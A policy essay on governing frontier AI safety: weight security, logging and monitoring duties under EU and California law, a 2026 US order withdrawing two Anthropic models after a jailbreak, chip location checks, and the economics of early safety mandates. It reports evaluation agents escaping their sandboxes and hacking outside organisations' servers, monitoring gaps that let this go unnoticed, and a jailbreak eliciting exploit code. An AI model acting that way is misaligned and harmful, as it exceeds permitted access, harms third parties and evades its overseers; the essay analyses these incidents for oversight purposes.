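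*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government agencies or industry bodies set up these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough protection. They may have been wrong about some industries, but their reasoning applies fairly directly to model weights.

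Another reply is that no company should have to hold off a foreign intelligence service alone. This seems right for SL5, and RAND says much the same. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could share intelligence with developers, test their defences and let them use its staff-vetting programmes. A developer that has not reached SL5 may therefore be waiting for help that only a government can give, which isn't deferral as defined here. But this does little to excuse a company still short of SL3. RAND also warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against organisations on their own soil.

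Companies may also delay because they worry that early spending will protect models that will soon be worth little. This worry has more force for specialised hardware, which a company may have to replace when the next generation of chips arrives, than for buildings. If a model leads the field for only six months, a facility that takes three years to build will open long after that model has lost its commercial value, but it will protect whichever models are inside it by then. A model may also remain dangerous after it loses its commercial value. One that can help a novice make a weapon can still do so after its developer retires it, so its theft would still add to the danger unless models that anyone can download had become just as capable.

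Weight security also can't stop a rival from imitating a model. Meserole described adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's answers without the developer's permission. The new model picks up many of the abilities and none of the safeguards. This makes guarding the weights less valuable, since a rival can copy some of the model's abilities through ordinary use. Guarding them still has value because a thief with the weights has the complete model, while a distiller has to send a great many questions that the developer can notice and block.

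### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, explains what "adequate" means. Signing the code is voluntary, but doing so gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the act.

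A company that signs the code must write down a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These have to include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is roughly RAND's SL3, as well as any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do. A draft of the code set SL3 as the minimum, but the final version doesn't mention RAND's levels. The company must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, but it doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. If someone steals the weights, the company must report the breach within five days.

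The code also lets a company introduce its security measures in stages as its models become more capable. That is reasonable for login rules and software controls. But given the timeline, it allows a company to put off an isolated facility for too long, unless the regulator insists that the company plan for the models it expects to have in three years. The code's instruction to consider models' expected capabilities as well as their current ones gives the regulator some basis for insisting. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the act's rules on these models.

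California requires less than the EU. Its Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as METR note, and the framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on security, is partly a response to this law. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by describing modest protections honestly and then maintaining them. It also requires a developer to report a theft of weights only if the theft has led to death or injury. If a foreign government copied a developer's best model and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to tell the EU within five days of discovering the theft, but this part of California's law would not require a report.

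## Logging, user checks and monitoring of AI systems

A developer can report a theft or stop misuse only after somebody notices it. Developers therefore need records of what users and models do, software that searches those records, some idea of who the users are, and staff who respond to alarms.

| Part | What it records | Who pays | Who benefits most | Before or after an incident or rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
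| Activity logs | What users ask, and what models reply and do | The developer, and customers who lose some privacy | Investigators and victims of misuse | Anthropic kept them longer for one model before any rule |
| Misuse detection | Exchanges that look harmful | The developer, and users it blocks by mistake | Possible victims, mostly strangers | Anthropic started before any rule and tightened it after an order |
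| User checks | Identity documents, faces, company registrations | The developer and the user | The public, and governments that limit access | Anthropic began some checks two months before an order |
| Oversight of agents | An agent's reasoning and actions | The developer | Owners of systems that an agent might reach | OpenAI had it for much of its work, but extended it to some tests only after an incident |
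| Incident reporting | What went wrong, when, and for whom | The company that reports, which risks an investigation | Victims, regulators and other developers | An EU duty came before the 2026 incidents |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | The chipmaker and its customers | The US government | Nvidia built optional software after Congress took up a mandate |

### Keeping logs

A chatbot's log holds the user's messages, the replies, the account and the time. The log of an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, also holds the commands the agent ran.

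Storing text costs very little. The service in the earlier example generates 6 terabytes a day. At a typical cloud price of $23 per terabyte a month, keeping the last 30 days would cost about $4,100 a month, and keeping the last six months would cost about $25,000 a month. Backups, security and search tools add to that, but a company that runs a service of this size can easily afford them.

Customers' objections are a bigger obstacle. A law firm or hospital may want its data deleted at once, because any stored copy can leak or end up in a lawsuit. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and stop jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this change "carries real costs for us with customers". No law required the change, so it is evidence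 against the claim that companies add safeguards only when forced to.

Unlike most safeguards, logs can't be added retroactively. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants and never recorded which version of its model ranked each one, it can start now, but it can't find out why the software rejected someone last year.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act deals with this by making recording part of the design. High-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs have to cover events that help with three tasks:

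- spotting situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor how it operates

The article sets more specific rules for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, any input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Other articles require both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

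Article 12 requires only high-risk AI systems to be able to keep logs, and it leaves much of the use of those logs to other rules. It doesn't require anyone to read them as they come in. A general chatbot or a developer's internal test is not high-risk merely because the model is powerful. Companies selling stand-alone high-risk systems have until December 2027 to comply, so there is no evidence yet of what the requirement costs or prevents.

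A rule for the finished product may also affect the company that supplies the model inside it. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a game-theoretic model by Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and a co-author, in which a general-purpose developer and a company that adapts its model each choose how much to spend on safety. If a rule covers only the second company and sets a standard no higher than the companies would have reached anyway, the developer may cut its own effort by more than the other adds, making the product less safe than with no rule. Well-chosen duties on both can make the product safer and sometimes leave both companies better off. The AI Act puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, but Article 12 isn't among them.

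### The June 2026 withdrawal

Logs record what an account did, but not necessarily who was using it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to treat users differently based on nationality, but the company had no way to do this.

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend software against attack. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

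The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including some from rivals, could do the same. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, it would stop all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter.

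On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers had had access to Fable 5 for three days before losing it for almost three weeks.

Anthropic had begun in April to verify some consumers' identities with a government document and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. But these checks could not have sorted users by nationality. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists a driver's licence among the accepted documents, and a licence usually doesn't establish citizenship. An organisation can verify itself with its name, address and registration number, which don't establish its employees' nationalities.

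Many users also never log in to Claude, because they use another company's software that sends their requests to Anthropic automatically. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that a nationality limit could apply to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes data to the model. To comply, Anthropic would have needed its customers to check their own users too.

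The lack of a nationality check determined how many people lost the models, but it probably had little effect on how long the order lasted. Anthropic got the controls lifted through other measures. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. It also promised to look for security risks and report them, and to disclose malicious use of either model. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited these promises when it lifted the controls and reserved the right to reimpose them. Monitoring had, in effect, become a condition of selling the models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

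### Should Anthropic have been ready?

Checking every user's nationality would have been hard to justify in advance. Suppose, using invented figures, that the check costs $100 million to build and run, and that a company would lose $500 million in sales if a sudden order forced it to cut off every user. If foreign nationals account for 60 percent of those sales, the company would still lose $300 million with a perfect check, so the check would save $200 million. It is worth building only if the chance of such an order exceeds 50 percent. Nobody had much reason to put the chance that high, because the June order was, according to Greenberg Traurig, the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

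This calculation also leaves out the risks to users. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes how Anthropic's checks turn a selfie into a template of the user's face. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents and images. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on them and that its contracts limit what Persona may do with them. But the chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026, then reversed the decision after users objected. A store of passports from hundreds of millions of people would also attract thieves.

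A more limited plan would have been reasonable. US export law already treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and defence contractors have long restricted access by nationality. Anthropic could have asked its larger business customers in advance whether they could restrict access this way, and built a way to keep only those customers connected. If this cost $5 million and would save $50 million when used, it would be worth doing at any chance of use above 10 percent. The government let a set of US organisations back in first, which suggests that it might have accepted such an arrangement, though it had not offered one on 12 June.

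The lack of notice caused much of the damage. With even two weeks' notice, Anthropic could have cleared some customers before it cut off the rest. Officials who believe a model is dangerous have a good reason not to wait, but in this case other models on sale could find the same flaws.

### Watching customers more closely than tests

Developers had worked hard to monitor what their customers did with AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that they had monitored some of their own tests less carefully. The tests measured how well their models could hack, in environments meant to keep the models away from real systems. Agents got out and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

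OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, a team there saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the company made repairs after an outage that the agents had caused, then restarted its evaluations. In the break-in that followed, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not know that its models were responsible until 20 July, after another alert led to an investigation.

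OpenAI already had a better monitor, software that checks a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this software monitored many of the company's training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the agents escaped. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

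That estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI made the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had let the evaluation continue after the June alert. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, during training or evaluation. It also now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

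Anthropic had complete records of its evaluations but did not detect incidents in them promptly. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched 141,006 stored evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. The earliest was from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months without anyone examining it closely enough. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic initially reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

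Both companies had switched off protections that their customers got. They had a decent reason to remove those that block a model's actions, since a test of what a model can do is useless if a classifier keeps stopping the model. But that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts a person.

False alarms are a better objection, because real incidents are so rare. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would have raised about 1,410 false alarms. At ten minutes each, one person could check them in about six weeks, which is a small amount of work for keeping agents out of strangers' computers. The same error rate would be unmanageable in a service with hundreds of millions of users, where a company needs a second, more accurate monitor to check the alarms before a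 person does. False alarms are also a bigger problem if each one stops an expensive training run.

The monitoring would have required computing and staff time from the developers, while most of the benefit would have gone to Hugging Face and the other victims, whose losses were an externality. But OpenAI had also put itself at risk, since its agents entered the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI had already built the chain-of-thought monitor and was running it elsewhere, so a belief that internal tests were safe seems a more likely explanation for the gap than a wish to save resources. That would make the gap a misjudgement rather than deferral. Both companies now say that such tests need much stronger controls.

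Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned in the summer that two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. Meta has since said that one of its models also hacked real systems during testing. Developers that have disclosed no incidents may have had none or may not have looked for any.

### The Commission's response

Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. Until 2 August 2026, the European Commission could not fine them for failing to do so, and these incidents happened before that date. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. One official said the incidents showed that developers need to put "the necessary monitoring activities" in place.

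Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, was then adding 38 staff, and that the Commission had launched a tool for whistleblowers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by late August the Commission had sent more than 30 AI companies questions about safety, security and training, its first regulatory move under the act.

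OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and "monitoring how models are used".

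The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies. The dispute will probably depend on whether the act's research exemption covers the tests. Some lawyers think it does, since the models were not on sale in that setting. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the act covers a model once customers use it but not during internal research, when its developer knows least about what it can do.

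An investigation could also discourage developers from searching their own logs for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents this way, though no regulator had told it to look, and it now faces a possible fine. A developer that never searched has nothing to disclose. The Commission could reduce this problem by being lenient with developers that promptly and voluntarily report incidents and severe with those that fail to monitor their systems.

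### Where the chips are

The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions by sending chips through other countries. With a location check, the exporter or the government could find out if a chip licensed for Malaysia had ended up in Beijing.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A server at a known place sends the message, and the chip answers with a signature made from a secret key inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow answer is weaker evidence of location, because the network may be busy.

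The check needs a well-protected key in the chip, because without one another computer can answer in the chip's place. A seller can't easily change the hardware later to add secure storage for that key. A software update can add the timing but not the storage, and the owner of a smuggled chip has good reason to refuse the update.

The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would give exporters 180 days to add location checks, require them to report diverted or tampered chips, and phase in stronger protections later. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published as a proposed amendment would allow a year and require only technology that is "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. Designing a new chip takes longer than either deadline, so companies would at first have to rely on existing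 designs. Under the House version, chips already abroad would need a check only if someone re-exported them or transferred them within the country where they are.

Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, objects to building controls into them. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers and hostile governments a way in and damage trust in American technology. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged tracking and shutdown features in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied installing them. The security argument is strong against a switch that disables chips remotely, since one stolen key could stop data centres around the world. It is weaker against a check that only times a reply, but foreign buyers may not trust a promise that the function won't be expanded, particularly when the Senate version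 has a second phase.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate a chip's location, partly by timing replies from its servers, and that customers could choose to install it. This suggests a basic check was feasible without a mandate, though Nvidia built it while bills were already before Congress. An optional check can help an honest data centre account for its chips, but it does little about smuggling because the customers the government most wants to find are the least likely to install it.

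The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In mid-July, senators were expected to include it in the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026) from Senator Banks's office, but neither chamber had passed it on its own. In May, the Senate had unanimously passed a related bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) from Senator Warner's office. Rewards need no new hardware and can help trace chips already smuggled, but they work only if someone who knows about the shipment is willing to talk.

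## Whether to require safety capacity before the capability arrives

The chip-location bills in Congress would give companies less time than it takes to design a new chip. A law passed a few years earlier could have allowed enough time. But legislators would have had to guess which chips would matter and how smugglers would move them, and a wrong guess costs money without protecting anyone.

### The legislator's calculation

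Suppose that some piece of safety capacity costs 10 whenever companies build it, and that there is a 20 percent chance that the capability that makes it necessary will arrive. If companies start building only then, the public suffers 80 in harm before the capacity is ready. (The figures are invented, and the example ignores discounting.)

If legislators wait, there is no cost or harm four times out of five. The fifth time, companies pay 10 and the public suffers harm of 80, so waiting leads to an average loss of 18. If legislators act early and specify the right safeguard, the cost is 10 and there is no harm.

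But they may have only an even chance of specifying the right capacity. Companies still pay the first 10. In one case out of ten, the capability arrives and the capacity is useless, so companies pay another 10 and the public still suffers the 80 in harm. That adds 9 on average, for a total of 19, which is slightly worse than waiting.

| What legislators do | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Wait | 18 |
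| Act early, certain to specify the right safeguard | 10 |
| Act early, even chance of specifying the right one | 19 |
| Act early, certain to specify the wrong one | 28 |

Early action wins when the chance of specifying the right safeguard exceeds 10/18, or about 56 percent. More generally, it wins when

q > C / (p × (C + H))

where q is the chance of specifying the right safeguard, C is the cost of the capacity, p is the chance that the capability arrives, and H is the harm that building late allows. If the capability has a 40 percent chance of arriving, legislators need to be only 28 percent sure of the safeguard. If it has less than an 11 percent chance, they should wait even if they are certain what to require.

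A company that pays for none of the harm would compare 10 now with an average of 2 later, so it would wait in all of these cases. So the fact that no company is building the capacity is not evidence that building it would be premature.

### Arguments for acting early

Much of the case for acting early depends on lead time. The harm reaches 80 only because the capacity takes a long time to build. If companies could build it fast enough to limit the harm to 30, waiting would cost 8 on average and legislators should wait. The strongest protection for model weights takes years to build. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that governments also need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers.

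The same essay contains some of the best evidence against writing detailed rules early. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to include a system that limited copying. People soon copied music on personal computers, which the law didn't cover. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese startup DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

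Those laws were tied to a particular device and price, which is a reason to avoid such details but not necessarily to avoid acting early. A guarded building protects whatever model is inside it, whereas a list of forbidden chatbot topics may be out of date within a year. A company can also change its software quickly, as OpenAI did when it tightened its security in August 2026. The argument from lead time therefore works best for capacity that is slow to build and useful for many models.

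Some capacity is impossible to add later, or much more expensive. If late construction cost 30 instead of 10, waiting would cost 22 on average, and legislators would need to be only 45 percent sure of the safeguard. Logs are an extreme case, because nobody can record last year's events. Gans (2024) gives another example in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. AI can fake historical photographs and documents, so he suggests building a library of authentic records now, with time stamps that nobody can alter. People would then be reluctant to trust a "1960s photograph" that surfaced later without an early stamp. A library built after the fakes had spread would be much less useful.

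Rules can also be hard to reverse. Bryan and Teodoridis describe how nuclear researchers in the 1950s were working on dozens of types of reactor. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules increasingly suited those designs. Light water reactors came to dominate worldwide, though experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for safety or efficiency. If a wrong rule does another 10 of damage by shutting out better designs, legislators in the example need to be 71 percent sure before they act.

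A duty to keep logs doesn't rule out any design in this way, but requiring some kinds of safety capacity does favour one way of developing AI over another. A rule that every developer must keep its weights secret would stop developers from publishing them, and many researchers and small companies depend on published weights. Bryan and Teodoridis would restrict developers in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable. Theft of a dangerous model's weights probably meets that test, so even these sceptics could accept an early rule.

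Another argument for a rule is that a company that builds the capacity alone takes on a cost its rivals avoid, while a rule makes all of them pay. But the rule can't reach every rival, and it doesn't burden all of them equally. A cost that a large developer hardly notices could put a small one out of business, and the large developer may support the rule partly for that reason. Exempting small companies would help, but DeepSeek showed that a cheap model can also be powerful. Foreign rivals are less of a problem when the rule applies to everything sold in a country, just as a Japanese carmaker has to meet American standards to sell cars in America. But such a rule wouldn't cover a foreign developer that sells only at home, and its model weights could still be stolen.

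Finally, rules may get harder to pass as a product spreads. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can control a technology early on but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as adding that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the harms are hard to know early because a new technology is still changing and its effects become clear only once people use it widely.

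According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted governments to keep options open, move in small steps and prefer choices with low fixed costs. He did not conclude that they should commit early, although supporters of early mandates often cite the second half of his dilemma. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. An isolated data centre built to keep out the most capable states has all four features. His reasoning better supports requiring the cheap early stages, such as designs, trained staff and a suitable site, than requiring the finished building.

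Entrenchment also gives an industry only limited protection. In 1970 Congress imposed pollution limits that no American carmaker knew how to meet, even though the carmakers were among the largest companies in the world. In June 2026 the US government got two AI models withdrawn in a single evening. Governments can act late and forcefully, particularly after a disaster has made the public angry, but they can't make a three-year construction project finish in three months.

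Airbags and catalytic converters show how early mandates have worked in practice. Because people were already dying in crashes and breathing smog, the two cases test whether legislators can specify a safeguard before it is ready, but not whether they can forecast a danger. If the danger is certain, legislators in the example need to be only 11 percent sure of the safeguard.

### Airbags

The fight over requiring airbags or other passive restraints lasted through five presidencies.

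| Year | What happened to the requirement |
|---|---|
| 1972 | A federal appeals court blocks it because the specification of the test dummy is too vague |
| 1976 | The transportation secretary declines to impose it and arranges a voluntary trial instead |
| 1977 | His successor orders it, starting with some 1982 models |
| 1981 | A new administration cancels it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rules that the government gave inadequate reasons for cancelling it |
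| 1984 | A new rule sets quotas, which carmakers can also meet with automatic belts |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags themselves |

In the 1972 ruling, the judges accepted that the government could demand technology that was not yet ready. The government had chosen a workable safeguard but did not yet have a reliable test for it. The judges objected that two laboratories could crash the same model of car and get different results, so a carmaker couldn't know whether it had complied.

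General Motors took the early rule seriously and prepared to make about 100,000 airbag cars a year, but it sold only about 10,000 over the three model years from 1974 to 1976. The low sales don't prove that buyers disliked airbags, because the company offered them only on some of its larger and more expensive cars. General Motors had paid for capacity in expectation of a mandate that kept being postponed, and it lost more than rivals that had prepared less. This gave executives good reason to doubt the next deadline.

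NHTSA estimates that airbags saved about 50,000 lives up to 2017. It also attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Most of those killed were children, or adults sitting very close to the steering wheel, and nearly 90 percent of the deaths were in vehicles built before 1998.

The federal test contributed to those deaths. It required the bag to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash, so carmakers used bags that inflated with great force. That force could break the neck of a child leaning towards the dashboard. Engineers had warned about this since the early 1970s. NHTSA allowed weaker bags from 1997, and from 2003 it phased in a requirement for bags that adjust to the person in the seat.

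Most adults were still much safer with the early bags than without them. By the government's 2003 estimate of lives saved, airbags had saved about 44 people for each one they killed, even if all 290 deaths had happened by then. But the early passenger bags probably did more harm than good for children in the front seat, which the overall ratio doesn't show.

The airbag rule was therefore partly right, whereas the worked example assumes that a rule is either wholly right or wholly wrong. Suppose instead that a flawed safeguard prevents three-quarters of the harm and costs another 10 to correct. If the capability arrives, the flaw then costs 30 instead of 90. Early action costs 13 on average if there is an even chance of a flaw and 16 if a flaw is certain, compared with 18 for waiting. Acting early can therefore be better than waiting even if legislators get many details wrong, provided they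 have chosen roughly the right kind of safeguard and someone corrects the mistakes.

The best argument against having required airbags in the mid-1970s is that powerful airbags killed children, and the problem took years to correct. Children in the 1970s often rode in the front seat without a belt, so an early mandate might have killed many more of them. The government's forecast of the benefits was also too optimistic. In 1977 it expected automatic restraints to save about 9,000 lives a year once every car had them, but in 2017 frontal airbags saved about 2,800. The comparison is a little unfair, because few Americans wore seat belts in 1977 and about 90 percent did by 2017, which left fewer deaths for airbags to prevent. Because so few people wore belts in the 1970s, an early mandate would probably still have saved far more people than it killed.

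### Catalytic converters

In December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that new cars emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) by the 1975 model year than 1970 models did. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90 percent from their 1971 level by the 1976 model year. No company had a car in production that could meet these limits. Congress based them mainly on estimates of how clean the air had to be to protect people's health.

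There was some reason to doubt that the industry would have moved quickly on its own. In 1969 the largest carmakers had settled a lawsuit in which the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They admitted no wrongdoing.

The law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to postpone the deadline by one year if companies had tried in good faith to meet it and the technology was not available. Carmakers applied in 1972, and the agency refused. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the agency. Much as in the worked example, the judges compared the harm from wrongly granting a delay with the harm from wrongly refusing one. The air would be somewhat dirtier for a year in the first case, while in the second a major carmaker might be unable to sell cars and its workers would lose their jobs.

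The agency then granted the extra year but set interim limits for 1975, which were strictest in California. Congress allowed more time in 1974, during the oil crisis. The agency granted another year in 1975, after tests suggested that converters might give off a harmful mist of sulphuric acid. In 1977 Congress rewrote the schedule again.

| Pollutant | Original limit and model year | What happened |
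|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams per mile, 1975 | Same limit, 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile, 1975 | Same limit, 1981, with waivers for some cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile, 1976 | Loosened to 1.0 from 1981; 0.4 phased in from 1994 |

Carmakers missed every original deadline by five years or more, but most of them fitted catalytic converters to their 1975 cars. A converter passes exhaust over a coating of platinum or similar metals, which turns most of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Fuel economy improved in the same year, partly because engineers no longer had to reduce pollution by adjusting engines in ways that wasted fuel.

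Leaded gasoline ruins catalytic converters, so a second rule was necessary. The EPA required large filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline from July 1974, before the 1975 models arrived. No carmaker could have arranged that alone, and oil companies would have had little reason to supply a fuel that hardly any cars needed. As the use of leaded gasoline declined, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. Congress had not set the 1975 deadline for that purpose, so the unintended effects of legislating early can be good.

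The law was much easier to get right because it limited pollution and let companies choose the equipment. Honda met the original 1975 limits with an engine that burned fuel more cleanly and needed no converter. A law requiring converters would have made Honda add one unnecessarily. But such limits depend on good measurement. A laboratory can collect a car's exhaust and weigh the pollutants in it. Nobody can similarly measure how well a developer's security would hold up against a foreign intelligence service.

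Airbags and catalytic converters both ran years late, but the delays had different effects on companies that had prepared. The EPA kept interim emissions limits in force while the final ones were delayed, so General Motors, which had invested heavily in converters, could use them on nearly all its 1975 cars. When the airbag requirement was delayed, nothing replaced it, and GM's investment in airbags was largely wasted.

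### Learning before and after release

Congress could set strict limits in 1970 because scientists already understood a good deal about smog. Legislators know much less about the harm that future AI models may do, and economists disagree about whether legislators should therefore slow the technology down. Three recent economic models address this question. None includes a requirement to build safety capacity, but their results depend on whether society can reverse a mistake, and safety capacity can make mistakes easier to reverse.

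Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy whose sectors can each switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. There is some chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster eventually reveals the danger, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Until then, each quiet year makes a disaster look less likely. If the damage from a disaster would be large, a sector should switch only when

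yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance that a dangerous technology causes its disaster, η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back, and the loss covers all later years in today's money.

In their example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is 50 percent. A sector that switches at the start therefore has a 0.5 percent chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology in the first year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully. If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

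The slower pace for a better technology comes partly from an assumption that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. It also comes from a discount rate of 4 percent, barely above the growth rate of 3.8 percent. Most of the technology's value then lies in the distant future, so a delay now sacrifices little of it. A higher discount rate would shorten the waits. Acemoglu and Lensman warn readers to treat the results with caution.

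Companies in this economy count only part of the damage, so they switch too early, and sectors may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax would delay every sector without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can do better than leaving companies alone by keeping the most dangerous sectors out until the technology has a long enough safe record.

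Safety capacity would shorten these waits. Their formula implies that, with the slower-growing technology, even the least dangerous sector should wait about 18 years. If logs, spare systems and trained staff halved the chance of getting stuck, the wait would fall to about 12 years. A company that wants to release its products sooner could therefore have reason to support requiring such capacity early. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly say that faster adoption can become optimal if rules prevent misuse.

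Gans thinks people often have to use a technology to learn about it, and he disputes the assumption that they learn simply by letting time pass. A laboratory can test whether a drug is toxic, but it can't easily find out how a chatbot will change the way millions of students work. In his model, wider use makes people more likely to discover any harm.

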